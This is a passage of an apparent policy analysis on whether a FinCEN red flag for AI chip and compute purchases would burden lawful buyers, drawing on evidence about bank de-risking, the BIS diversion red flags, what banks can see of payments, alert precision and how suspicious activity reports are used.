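Remittances mostly didn't become more expensive as banks de-risked, although many people had expected prices to rise everywhere. Nance and colleagues report that the average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017. By early 2025 it was 6.5%, according to a speech from the Bank for International Settlements. The fall might have been faster without de-risking. Rice and von Peter found that costs fell less where more correspondents had left, and that every country where costs rose had lost correspondents. They also warn that price surveys may miss routes that have become prohibitively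 expensive.

### What governments have found

The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy names three groups that banks were most often dropping or restricting: small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that generate little correspondent business. All three bring in little revenue and cost a lot to check, as the keep-or-drop formula would predict. But the Treasury relied on consultations, which can reasonably identify who has complaints but are a poor way to measure how much of the problem comes from regulation.

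Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, surveyed ten banks about account applications and closures for its *Thematic review of the de-risking phenomenon* (2025). In 2024 the banks rejected about 11% of applications from companies and other organisations, and the rate was rising. Most of these rejections were unrelated to anti-money-laundering law, but about half of the closures of organisations' accounts were due to obligations under that law.

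In Finland, the rules seem to matter more when a bank drops an existing customer than when it refuses a new one, possibly because banks must monitor a customer for as long as the account is open. However, the banks themselves supplied their reasons for refusing or dropping customers, and FIN-FSA complains that they keep poor records of rejections and closures.

Finnish banks rejected only about 0.8% of applications from private individuals. FIN-FSA thinks this is probably because the law requires banks to offer individuals a basic account.

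### The case against blaming anti-money-laundering rules

Nance and colleagues accept that banks withdrew from some regions and sectors, but doubt that anti-money-laundering enforcement was the main reason or that the harm was deep and widespread. In *Blame Game*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, Nance and Tsingou go further and argue that large banks used the threat of withdrawal to get looser rules.

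Their first argument is that correspondent banking had been shrinking since at least 2011, before the record penalties of 2012 and 2014. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the decline to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which banks chose to concentrate on their main markets and tighter capital rules made correspondent banking less attractive.

The decline almost certainly began before the penalties, but banks usually know about an investigation long before the public does, as Nance and Tsingou acknowledge. Borchert and colleagues also found that the concentration of business among correspondents within each corridor was steady until 2014 and then rose every year. The penalties could have accelerated the decline.

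Large banks explained the withdrawals differently from smaller banks and banking authorities. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 95% of large international banks cited concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason, compared with 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. The authorities and the smaller banks were more likely to mention profitability or a change in how much risk the large banks wanted to take. The 95% figure deserves some suspicion because large banks have a reason to blame rules they would like to see relaxed.

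The smaller banks took no part in the decisions, however, so the 19% isn't very reliable either. Later surveys didn't settle the matter. In a survey the Financial Stability Board published in 2017, about 40% of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, and 22% gave reasons related to compliance and reputation. About a third said a relationship was no longer profitable because of the required checks "or other economic reasons", as Rice and von Peter put it. That answer combines the cost of the checks with other economic reasons, so it does little to separate the effect of rules from that of profit.

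Nance and colleagues also think that people exaggerate the penalties. By the IMF's count, anti-money-laundering cases accounted for only 16% of banks' total misconduct costs, and the largest penalties mostly punished deliberate or repeated sanctions violations. They point out that HSBC's 2012 penalty equalled 0.07% of the bank's total holdings.

Total holdings are an odd measure of the penalty's size, because a bank owes most of what it holds to others. The penalty was about 12% of HSBC's 2012 profit, according to figures from Nance and colleagues. That didn't endanger the bank, but it was large enough that its managers would certainly have noticed.

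The distinction between money laundering and sanctions is valid for the 2010s, but it isn't reassuring about AI compute, because export controls work a lot like sanctions. Both forbid dealings with particular parties and places. If banks mainly feared sanctions penalties, they may be more nervous about a red flag for smuggled chips than about an ordinary money-laundering one.

The last argument is that the predicted disaster did not happen. Payments grew in both number and value while correspondent banks were withdrawing, and remittances grew too. Nance and colleagues caution that this doesn't show what would have happened if the correspondents had stayed. They also note that the value of payments fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions between 2011 and 2019.

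A later study of exporters by Borchert and colleagues weakens the review's argument. A country's total payments can grow because its large companies are doing well, even while small exporters lose foreign customers. The sceptics seem right that most countries escaped a crisis, but national totals can't show whether most small firms did.

Some evidence suggests that profit matters regardless of the rules. GTR's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite* quotes bankers who expected rising interest rates to help revive correspondent banking, because banks earn interest on their business with each other. One said their institution had already expanded its correspondent banking. If higher revenue brings relationships back while the rules stay the same, low revenue was part of the reason they ended.

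Nobody has yet shown whether anti-money-laundering rules caused most of the decline. The listing study and the Colombian study best isolate the effect of rules, because each starts from a dated official decision. Rice and von Peter can only partly separate rules from profit. Borchert and colleagues isolate the effect of losing a correspondent bank, whatever the bank's reason for leaving. The charity survey, the Treasury's strategy and the Finnish review can't isolate the effect of rules at all, because they depend on what people said about their own situation.

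Someone deciding whether to publish a compute red flag needs to know whether a new official warning would make some lawful customers lose service they would otherwise have kept, not what caused most of the decline. The listing study suggests that a warning can at least reduce how much business banks do with the people it covers, and the Finnish closures suggest that compliance duties do cause some customers to lose their accounts.

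### What would apply to a red flag for AI compute

In all these cases, banks reacted to a country, a type of organisation or another bank. A compute red flag would apply to a product, and a bank might see only a few payments for it a year. The lending pause after the US chip rule of November 2026 is a closer match.

The finding most likely to apply to AI compute purchases is that small customers suffer more. Small exporters, small charities and local Pacific banks all had more trouble than their larger counterparts. International banks in the Pacific kept their correspondent banks more easily, partly because they had more developed compliance systems and could offer more business. A large cloud company has similar advantages over the twelve-person server company.

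Buyers of AI compute also seem more likely to face slower service than to have their accounts closed. Most of the charities' complaints were about delays, fees and paperwork, and banks would cause more of these if a red flag prompted them to ask who will use the servers. Statistics on account closures would miss most of these problems.

Restrictions could also reach companies far from the United States, because correspondent banks limit which customers smaller banks can serve. A bank in Fiji might turn away a local data centre without having read FinCEN's list. If the charities' experience is any guide, banks and examiners could stay cautious for years after FinCEN withdrew the red flag.

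Borchert and colleagues also found that an exporter lost less when many other firms in its industry had lost access to correspondent banks too, probably because foreign buyers had fewer unaffected suppliers to switch to. A compute red flag could easily do more harm by affecting firms unevenly. If small cloud providers had trouble paying for servers and the largest cloud companies didn't, customers could switch to the largest companies.

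It would be a mistake to predict from these effects that a compute red flag would cause small cloud providers to lose 57% of their revenue, or 60% of them to lose their accounts. When an exporter's bank lost a correspondent, the bank had more trouble making foreign payments for any of its customers. A compute red flag would leave the bank's services intact and affect only the customers who matched it. Those customers could also try another bank, which would work if banks interpreted the red flag differently but not if they were all cautious.

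The findings about damage to whole economies don't apply to AI compute purchases either. Somalia and the Pacific islands were vulnerable because they already had few banking connections and depended heavily on money from abroad. No country depends on AI server purchases the way Somali families depend on remittances.

Banks dropped correspondents and money-transfer firms partly because they earned so little from them, but a company that borrows millions of dollars to buy servers can be a profitable customer. Some banks might decide it's worth learning to tell an honest server company from a smuggler. They would have much less reason to make that effort for a university lab or a startup that makes one large purchase a year.

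## Which buyers the existing chip red flags would match

The US government has already written a red-flag list for companies that sell AI chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) contains eleven red flags and seven checks for sellers to make. An agency drafting a compute list for banks would probably start from it.

The guidance isn't a regulation, but sellers can't safely ignore it. The law firm WilmerHale argues in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) that the guidance documents BIS issued that day give exporters "knowledge", which can make a licence necessary for a sale that otherwise wouldn't need one. It also reports that a senior BIS official had recently promised larger penalties where red flags were present.

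### What the eleven flags look for

BIS doesn't explain each flag, but most of the reasons are easy to guess. One flag matches customers who had never received advanced chips before export controls on them began in October 2022, and another matches customers who had, but who have received significantly more since. A Chinese company that lost its direct supply that month would have needed a middleman, whose orders would have started or jumped soon afterwards.

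Many honest buyers' orders also jumped during the AI boom that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Together, the two flags match every buyer except those who already had advanced chips before the boom and haven't bought many more since.

Five flags look for shell companies and hidden destinations:

- a home address, with no other place where the buyer will use the chips
- little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between the English version of a website and the others
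- an unknown delivery or installation address, or a headquarters that the seller can't identify
- a recipient whose business doesn't normally need many such chips, such as a mail centre or a freight forwarder
- an end user whose address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company

Two flags are meant to catch forbidden buyers. One matches a customer whose address is the same as, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list. The other matches a purchaser in a country for which the chips need an export licence. The question about headquarters also helps identify such buyers, because a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer is elsewhere. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that this rule still applies.

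The remaining two flags concern data centres. A seller should worry if the data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, since the chips may be going elsewhere. It should also worry if a cloud provider can't confirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) quotes the law firm Gibson Dunn, which thought the new flags focused specifically on cloud providers.

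When BIS wrote the cloud flag, US export controls generally didn't bar a data centre from renting computing power to Chinese companies, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. BIS was worried about the narrower case of a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Since November 2026, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply such companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The flag has no minimum, so a provider that can't vouch for even one small user matches it.

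BIS limited the flags in some ways. The home-address flag applies only if the buyer wants more chips than one person could plausibly use, so a hobbyist who orders one or two doesn't match it. An electronics shop doesn't match the flag for unlikely recipients, although a furniture shop would. BIS also treats resale, holding inventory and renting out computing power as ordinary answers when a seller asks what a customer will do with the chips. Morrison Foerster stresses in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that a match is only a reason to look further.

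The seven checks tell the seller how to look further. BIS wants sellers to:

- find out when the customer was formed, and gives "after October 2022" as the example to watch for
- find out who owns the customer
- ask who will use the chips and whether they suit the customer's business
- tell the customer which destinations need a licence
- get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use
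- get a written statement from the data centre that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers
- look harder at data centres of 10 megawatts or more

BIS directs these checks at new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a list of mostly allied countries. It also recommends visiting the data centre or using an independent auditor.

### Four lawful buyers

None of the following hypothetical buyers is doing anything wrong.

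- The startup has eight employees and began in the United States in 2024. Everyone works from home, so it uses a virtual office as its business address, and its website is a single page. It is buying four servers to keep in rented space at a commercial data centre.
- The laboratory belongs to a large American university. It is buying its first AI server and plans to put it in a converted storeroom.
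- The small cloud provider opened in a developing country in 2023. It rents out chips by the hour to anyone who signs up online.
- The reseller has distributed electronics in the United States for fifteen years. It sold a few advanced servers before October 2022 and sells many now. It often buys them for stock, before it has found a customer.

| What the seller looks for | Startup | University lab | Small cloud provider | Reseller |
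|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips before October 2022, or many more since (two flags) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Home address and no other location | No | No | No | No |
| Little online presence, or mismatched websites | Yes | No | Maybe | No |
| Unknown installation address or headquarters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recipient with no obvious need for the chips | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Address shared with a restricted party, or similar | Maybe | No | No | No |
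| End user at a virtual, law or shipping office | Yes | No | No | No |
| Address in a country that needs a licence | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Data centre can't confirm power, cooling and space | No | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Cloud provider can't vouch for its users | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Check, not a flag:* formed after October 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All four buyers match a red flag on purchase history. The laboratory might argue that its university bought advanced chips years ago, but in that case the university has probably bought many more since and would match the other purchase-history flag instead. The only other flag the laboratory might match is the one on cooling, because its storeroom may not have enough. Its university is old and easy to find online, so it would not match the flags on a buyer's age or online presence.

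The startup has the most definite matches, and they all reflect that it is new or small, not that it has done anything wrong. It bought no chips before October 2022 because it didn't exist then. It has a virtual office because its eight employees work from home. It can explain both matches, but it will always match the history flag because it can't change its past purchases. BIS set no expiry for the October 2022 date, so a company founded in 2030 would match too.

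A buyer with a virtual office may share its address with hundreds of companies, one of which could happen to be on a restricted list. That would be a worse problem, because sharing premises with a listed company is one of the four red flags that may be enough on their own to establish a bank's knowledge.

For the small cloud provider, the hardest flag to clear is the one about users. Someone who signs up online gives a name, an email address and a card number, none of which shows where their employer is headquartered. The provider could investigate every user, but that would be expensive for a business that rents out chips by the hour. Whether the provider also matches the country flag depends on its location. BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries in November 2026, including Indonesia and Brazil, and sellers would presumably be wary of buyers there too.

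Resellers have the weakest grounds to object to being flagged. When a reseller buys for stock, nobody knows where the chips will end up, so a smuggler would want to buy from it. BIS sensibly lets the reseller either name its next customer or say that the chips are for stock and how likely it is to re-export them. The 2023 notice to banks from FinCEN and BIS is less precise. It includes "trading companies" among its suspicious recipients and doesn't exempt those that deal in electronics.

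A careful smuggler might match fewer flags than the startup. The smuggler could take over an old electronics company with a good website, give the address of a real data centre and sign every certificate. Several of the flags depend on whether a buyer will confirm something, which a dishonest buyer can do falsely and an honest cloud provider may decline to do if it isn't sure about its users. The site visits and auditors matter because they don't rely on the buyer's word.

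A seller can fairly easily clear most legitimate buyers that match the red flags. Its sales staff are already talking to a startup buyer about power and delivery dates, so asking for the data centre contract takes one more email. The seller also makes money from the sale if the answer resolves the concern.

### What a bank can see of the same purchase

Banks already have their own versions of some of these flags. The 2023 notice covers online presence, odd recipients and shared addresses, but not purchases before October 2022, a data centre's cooling or a cloud provider's users. FinCEN could quickly copy the missing flags into a new list, but banks would then have to apply them, often without knowing what their customers had bought.

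The law firm Davis Polk notes in *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* that export controls depend on the origin, nature and use of goods as well as on who the parties are. A bank needs only a name to check a payment against a sanctions list, but to judge an export it needs facts that others usually hold. How many of those facts the bank has depends on how the customer pays.

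If the startup pays for its servers by wire transfer, its bank sees the payer, the payee, the amount, the date and perhaps a short memo. FinCEN and BIS ask banks to look for product names in payment memos, but a customer can write "invoice 20731" instead. The payee may be a distributor that also sells laptops, printers and office phones, so its name doesn't show what the startup bought.

Stricter rules on payment data wouldn't necessarily help. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect and pass on identifying information for smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The proposal concerned who was sending and receiving money, and a bank could know both parties and still not know whether the invoice was for GPUs or printers.

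A card payment to a cloud company is even less informative. The card issuer sees the merchant's name, a code for the type of business, the date and the amount. The cloud company knows which chips the customer used, if any, and for how long, but it doesn't put this on the card statement. If the startup uses free credits from the cloud company, there is no payment.

In trade finance, by contrast, a bank can apply many of the seller's flags. In a common arrangement, the buyer's bank issues a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller once the seller presents documents showing that it has shipped the goods. The bank's file may include the contract, the invoice, export documents and an end-use certificate, which states who will use the goods and for what. The bank can notice that the invoice leaves out the end user, or that the goods are going to the bank that issued the letter of credit instead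 of to the buyer, which is a flag in the 2023 notice.

Buyers and sellers who trust each other often skip the letter of credit and trade on open account, meaning the seller ships first and the buyer pays later. The bank then sees only a wire transfer. FinCEN and BIS made open-account payments a red flag when they involve a known transshipment point (a place through which smugglers reroute goods) or when sensitive technology is named in the payment memo. This is reasonable, but it means banks are expected to be most alert when they have the fewest documents.

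An equipment loan usually names the goods too. The lender often takes the servers as security, so it wants to know their model, price and location in case it has to repossess them. It can also withhold the money until it gets the documents it wants. Some lenders to Asian data centres now demand proof of a US export licence before borrowers draw funds for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

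Banks tend to know the most about large purchases, because a company that needs $200 million for servers probably has to borrow. They know much less about a startup that pays by wire or a researcher who rents chips with a card.

### The proxies a bank would use

The obvious solution is for the bank to ask the customer what a payment is for. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) notes that the secrecy of suspicious activity reports (SARs) doesn't prevent this. BIS also accepts that banks generally rely on what customers tell them about export compliance, unless the banks have reason to think it may be false.

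However, a large bank can't ask about every payment. If it can't see the goods, it has to choose which customers to ask by using proxies, meaning things it can see that roughly correlate with buying AI chips. Four such proxies are readily available.

A bank could start by flagging every payment to a company known to sell AI servers. If a distributor has 1,000 business customers and 50 of them buy AI servers, the distributor can apply the BIS list to those 50. The bank sees that a customer paid the distributor but not what the customer bought, so it has to start with all 1,000, including those that bought only printers. It could ignore payments below $200,000, but it would still flag a hospital that is replacing its storage system, and it would miss anyone who buys one server at a time.

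Banks record what kind of business each customer runs, so they could also flag customers in cloud computing, data centres or electronics. But most cloud businesses never buy an advanced chip, and the flag would miss the laboratory, whose purchases would be recorded under "education".

Banks could also screen payments by country, as they already do for money laundering. Software can easily check the country, and a payment from a place with a reputation for smuggling will look more suspicious than the same payment from Canada. Screening this way would affect every technology company in a suspect country, including those that buy ordinary laptops. A buyer's headquarters and ownership would be closer to what BIS cares about, but they take longer to establish.

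Finally, a bank could use the age of the company, and this is probably how it would apply the seller's history flag. A bank doesn't know whether a customer received advanced chips before October 2022, because the customer may have paid through another bank, and the payments might not have named chips. But it does know when the company was formed. It would therefore end up flagging young companies, most of which have nothing to do with chips.

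Each proxy flags a larger group of customers than the BIS guidance describes. Combining the proxies narrows the group, but not very well. A bank that looks for young technology companies sending large payments to hardware sellers would tend to flag the startup and the small cloud provider, and would mostly miss the laboratory and a long-established data centre company.

The proxies also miss some smugglers. A smuggler who pays a middleman with a nondescript name won't appear on a list of payments to server sellers, and one who bought an old company won't be caught by a check for new companies.

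Asking the wrong customers can do harm, because a weak flag can turn into a strong one. Suppose the bank asks the small cloud provider who its users are, only because it is a young company making a large payment. The provider refuses because its contracts promise confidentiality. The refusal is another of the four flags that may establish knowledge by themselves, so the bank now has a reason to stop serving the customer.

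### When it helps to read the flags together

Defenders of red flags would say that banks are supposed to weigh all the circumstances rather than treat each flag as conclusive. That works in many cases, but how well depends on whether each flag adds new information.

An honest buyer might have any of four traits: no purchases before October 2022, formation after that date, a website with little content, or a virtual office. If one honest buyer in ten had each trait and the traits were independent, only one in 10,000 would have all four, and a bank would be right to pay attention to such a buyer.

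But the four traits are correlated, because new small companies tend to have all of them. If one honest buyer in ten is a new small company, and half of those have all four traits, then one honest buyer in twenty matches every flag, which is 500 times as many as if the traits were unrelated. An analyst who counts four flags against a startup is counting the fact that it is new four times.

Reading flags together helps much more when a company's newness doesn't explain one of them. Many honest startups have a virtual office, but far fewer also pay twice the market price and change the payment route on the last day. Similarly, many honest resellers buy for stock, but far fewer also give a false warehouse address.

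But the bank has to see the extra fact. It can see a change of payment route, but it can't tell that a customer is overpaying unless it knows what the customer bought. A seller, or a bank with a trade-finance or loan file, can compare many more of the flags with each other.

A bank considering all the circumstances should also weigh evidence in the customer's favour, which it may be better placed to find than a seller. The startup's main bank can see salaries, taxes, software subscriptions and money from a known investment fund. A shell company's account is more likely to show one large deposit followed by one large payment. An analyst with no knowledge of chips could often tell the two apart in a few minutes, so a bank that made this check would clear most startups quickly.

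That works only for the bank that holds the customer's main account. If the startup opened the account last week, the bank has no history to check. A correspondent bank that passes on a foreign payment usually doesn't know the customer. When the small cloud provider pays an American server seller in dollars, the correspondent sees a young foreign company, a hardware distributor and a large sum.

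## Whether false alarms would bury the real ones

When a customer matches a compute red flag, how seriously to take the match depends on the flag's precision, which is the share of flagged customers who are really doing what the flag is meant to detect. Nobody has measured precision for AI compute red flags, but simple arithmetic gives a good idea of what would raise or lower it.

### How to calculate precision

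Precision depends on three numbers:

- the base rate (b), the share of all buyers who are really doing the thing looked for
- the detection rate (d), the share of those guilty buyers who match the red flag
- the false-alarm rate (f), the share of lawful buyers who match it

Guilty buyers who match make up bd of all buyers, and lawful buyers who match make up (1 − b)f. So:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

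The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that 100,000 companies, universities and individuals buy AI compute in a year, and that a red flag matches 80% of the guilty buyers and 5% of the lawful ones.

If ten of the 100,000 buyers are covert developers, the red flag matches eight of them. It also matches 5% of the other 99,990, or about 5,000 lawful buyers. About one in 600 flagged buyers is therefore a covert developer.

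If the bank is instead looking for smugglers, and there are 1,000 of them, the red flag matches 800 smugglers and 4,950 lawful buyers. Precision is then 14%, so about one in seven matches is a smuggler.

Now suppose the bank checks only the 500 largest buyers, and five of the ten covert developers are among them. The red flag matches four of those five and about 25 lawful buyers, so precision is again 14%.

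| Illustration | Covert developers among all buyers | Smugglers among all buyers | Covert developers among the 500 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Guilty buyers | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| True alarms | 8 | 800 | 4 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | 4,950 | About 25 |
| Precision | 0.16% | 14% | 14% |

The red flag performs equally well in all three columns, and precision differs only because the base rate does. Whether false alarms bury the real ones therefore depends mostly on whom the bank is looking for and how large a purchase must be before the bank checks it.

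A size threshold works well for catching covert developers because frontier training is expensive. In the illustration, it removes more than 99% of the false alarms, but it also cuts the number of covert developers caught from eight to four. It would help much less against smugglers, who can make money on small orders.

Without a threshold, the red flag would reach 14% precision for covert developers only if it matched no more than about one lawful buyer in 2,000, instead of one in 20. The existing chip flags are far less selective than that, since the ones on purchase history match almost any buyer who is new or growing. The 80% detection rate is probably too high, because a careful covert developer may not match any flag.

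The number of covert developers is the least certain figure of all, and it may be zero. If it is, the red flag would still match about 5,000 buyers a year, and every match would be a false alarm.

### Combining several flags

The effect of a second flag is easiest to see in odds. If ten of 100,000 buyers are covert developers, the odds that a random buyer is one of them are 1 to 9,999. Covert developers are 16 times as likely as lawful buyers to match the red flag (80% versus 5%), so a match multiplies the odds by 16, to about 1 to 625.

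A second flag that is equally accurate and independent of the first multiplies the odds by 16 again, to about 1 to 39, or a precision of 2.5%. A third such flag raises precision to 29%. But each flag misses a fifth of the covert developers, so only about five of the ten would match all three.

Overlapping flags, such as those that match new companies, help much less. If half of the lawful buyers who match one flag also match the next, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.6, raising precision from 0.16% to 0.26%.

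A longer list can produce more false alarms if banks investigate every customer who matches any flag. BIS's guidance for chip sellers has eleven flags. If each one independently matched 5% of lawful buyers, 43% would match at least one.

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much better a bank could do by considering the context. It compares a simple count of red flags with the judgement of a language model called Jev, using synthetic records of 195,789 customers from Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, which had rated 2.82% of them as high-risk for money laundering.

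A computer program checked the customers against eight red flags based on Canadian guidance, such as a cash deposit of $10,000 or more. The simple method counted how many flags each customer matched. Jev also got the customer's profile and a summary of their transactions. It estimated the probability that the customer was high-risk and the probability that their occupation was high-risk, and the researchers multiplied the two to get a score.

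Two of the customers had the same flag, for wires abroad. One was a teacher who had received a single small wire, and the other was unemployed and had sent out five times as much money as came in. They scored the same on the simple count, but Jev's score for the unemployed customer was about 20 times the teacher's.

Yang and colleagues scored a sample of 4,000 customers. The simple count ranked a random high-risk customer above a random other customer 83% of the time, and Jev did so 92% of the time. If analysts could review only the top 5% of all customers, the count would catch 38% of the high-risk ones and Jev 49%. If 2.82% of all customers are high-risk, about 21% of the customers reviewed using the count would be high-risk, compared with about 28% using Jev.

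Combining different kinds of information also helped in the experiment. The flag count alone scored 83%, and Jev's rating of the customer's occupation alone scored 84%. Averaging the two rankings gave 90%.

These results are encouraging, but the labels were a bank's risk ratings, not confirmed cases of laundering, so Jev's performance may partly reflect agreement with the bank. The base rate was also 282 times as high as in the covert-developer illustration. If Jev did equally well there, the top 5% would contain about five covert developers and 4,995 lawful buyers, while the simple count would catch about four covert developers.

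A conventional model trained on 38,712 customers whom the bank had already rated did better than Jev. The 5% of customers it ranked as riskiest included 76% of the high-risk customers. Banks could perhaps train such a model on past cases to find smugglers, but they couldn't do this for covert developers, because there are no known cases.

### How investigators use the reports they already get

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Financial institutions also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which they have to file whether or not anything looks suspicious.

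If banks turned even 5,000 false alarms about compute into SARs, they would add about 0.1% to the yearly total, less than FinCEN receives on an average day. A tag like the ones for export controls would let investigators find these reports easily. But the few specialists who can tell a secret training project from an ordinary cloud business might struggle to keep up.

Bank analysts would also clear most of the alerts before anyone filed a SAR. The best data come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study of 19 large American banks. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 SARs, about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs.

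Together, these figures suggest that about 0.16% of alerts led to a follow-up inquiry, which happens to match the precision in the covert-developer illustration. Such a low figure would therefore be fairly normal for bank alerts, although an inquiry does not mean the customer was guilty.

If analysts cleared compute alerts at the same rate, about 5,000 alerts would become 200 SARs. If those included all eight covert developers, 4% of the SARs would identify one. But analysts would probably clear some of the eight, since a covert developer can be a real company with a plausible reason to buy servers.

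The 4% follow-up rate has several problems. The Bank Policy Institute represents large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. The data are nine years old, and investigators can use a SAR without contacting the bank that filed it. Still, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quoted the figure in a June letter to FinCEN, which suggests that no better figure has replaced it.

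The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's online portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Nine federal agencies could also download the data in bulk, and FinCEN doesn't track how they use it internally. The share accessed is probably higher for SARs, because someone at a bank has chosen to write each one.

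The government knows little about which reports are useful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes an earlier GAO finding that law enforcement agencies give FinCEN only limited data on this. GAO also criticised the Justice Department's first statistical report, which left out two agencies that track some of their use of the reports. FinCEN would have the same trouble telling whether a compute red flag was working unless it arranged in advance to find out.

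A SAR costs a bank money even if no one uses it. Banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute in 2024 said a SAR took them 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. At that rate, 200 SARs would keep about two people busy for a year, and 5,000 would need more than fifty. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether banks feel safe clearing an alert without filing.

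### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks behave when they fear being fined for failing to report suspicious transactions. The title refers to the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him.

In the model, a bank watches a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether there is a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting a lawful transaction.

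Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that a signal is right 90% of the time. (These numbers are made up too.) The bank finds 108 transactions suspicious, of which 9 are laundering, and misses one laundering transaction among the other 892. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $1,000 and that the government has a 10% chance of catching any laundering the bank doesn't report.

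With a fine of $1 million, ignoring a suspicious transaction costs the bank about $8,300 on average, so reporting it is cheaper. Ignoring an unsuspicious one costs only about $110, so the bank doesn't report it. The government gets 108 reports, and about 8% of them are right.

If the fine is $20 million, ignoring even a transaction that doesn't look suspicious costs the bank about $2,200 on average, so it reports all 1,000. Takáts wrote in the version published in 2011 that "more reports can mean less information". Here the government has a report on every launderer, but only 1% of the reports are right, so using them is no better than picking transactions at random.

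Cheaper reports have the same effect as higher fines. In this example, the bank starts to report everything once the fine passes about $9 million. If AI cut the cost of a report from $1,000 to $10, that threshold would fall to about $90,000. A compliance specialist interviewed by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to lead to more SARs, but not necessarily better ones.

Takáts proposes lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report to discourage useless ones. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government will investigate those crimes harder anyway, so a bank that doesn't report them already runs a greater risk of a fine. Politicians worried about a secret frontier AI project would probably want higher fines.

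The paper's American evidence fits the model but is fairly weak. Fines rose in the decade before 2006, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Money-laundering prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. But prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

A later study from Italy found no sign that additional reporting crowded out useful reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that they didn't. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly if the supervisors had taken action against them. They filed more high-quality reports as well as more low-quality ones.

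The Italian study is better evidence than the American trends because it compares banks in the same country at the same time. But it doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also implies that some pressure is useful. In the example, a fine of $1 million produces good reports and a fine of $50,000 produces none. The Italian supervisors' actions ranged from warning letters to requests for fines, and the study couldn't test each type separately. The pressure on the banks may have stayed within the useful range.

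Gara and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison of the United States and the Netherlands, after both countries gave banks more freedom to judge risk. Banks' reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied more on education, while banks in the United States, which relied more on harsh penalties, just filed more reports.

A compute red flag would probably push American banks towards the bad end of this range. BIS treats some red flags as possible proof that a bank knew of a violation, so failing to report one is risky, and a bank that knows little about chips will find it hard to explain why it cleared an alert.

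US policy is otherwise moving towards fewer, better reports. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress that the agency doesn't want banks to waste resources on reports "of little to no value to law enforcement" (*Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*, 2026). FinCEN and the bank regulators have proposed rules under which supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of isolated mistakes. The rules were still proposals in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If regulators finalise them and banks trust supervisors to follow them, banks would file fewer defensive reports in response to a compute red flag than they would today.

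### Reports as an archive

Defenders of the system object to treating each report as an alarm that somebody must answer, as this section has done so far. They say investigators mostly use reports as an archive, where an unread report adds almost nothing to their work and may become valuable years later when its subject turns up in another case.

Figures from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators support this. According to FinCEN, only 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank filing, but the main subject had at least one filing in 88.6% of them. In Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, the head of the unit, Guy Ficco, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right." He also called the filings puzzle pieces, which fits these figures better because so few investigations began with a filing.

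Other agencies also use the archive heavily. Government users ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data that year, and the FBI linked reports to 39% of its active investigations of complex financial crime. In 2020, GAO asked law enforcement agencies about doubling the dollar thresholds for reports, which would have cut the number of SARs by 21%. The agencies generally worried about losing intelligence.

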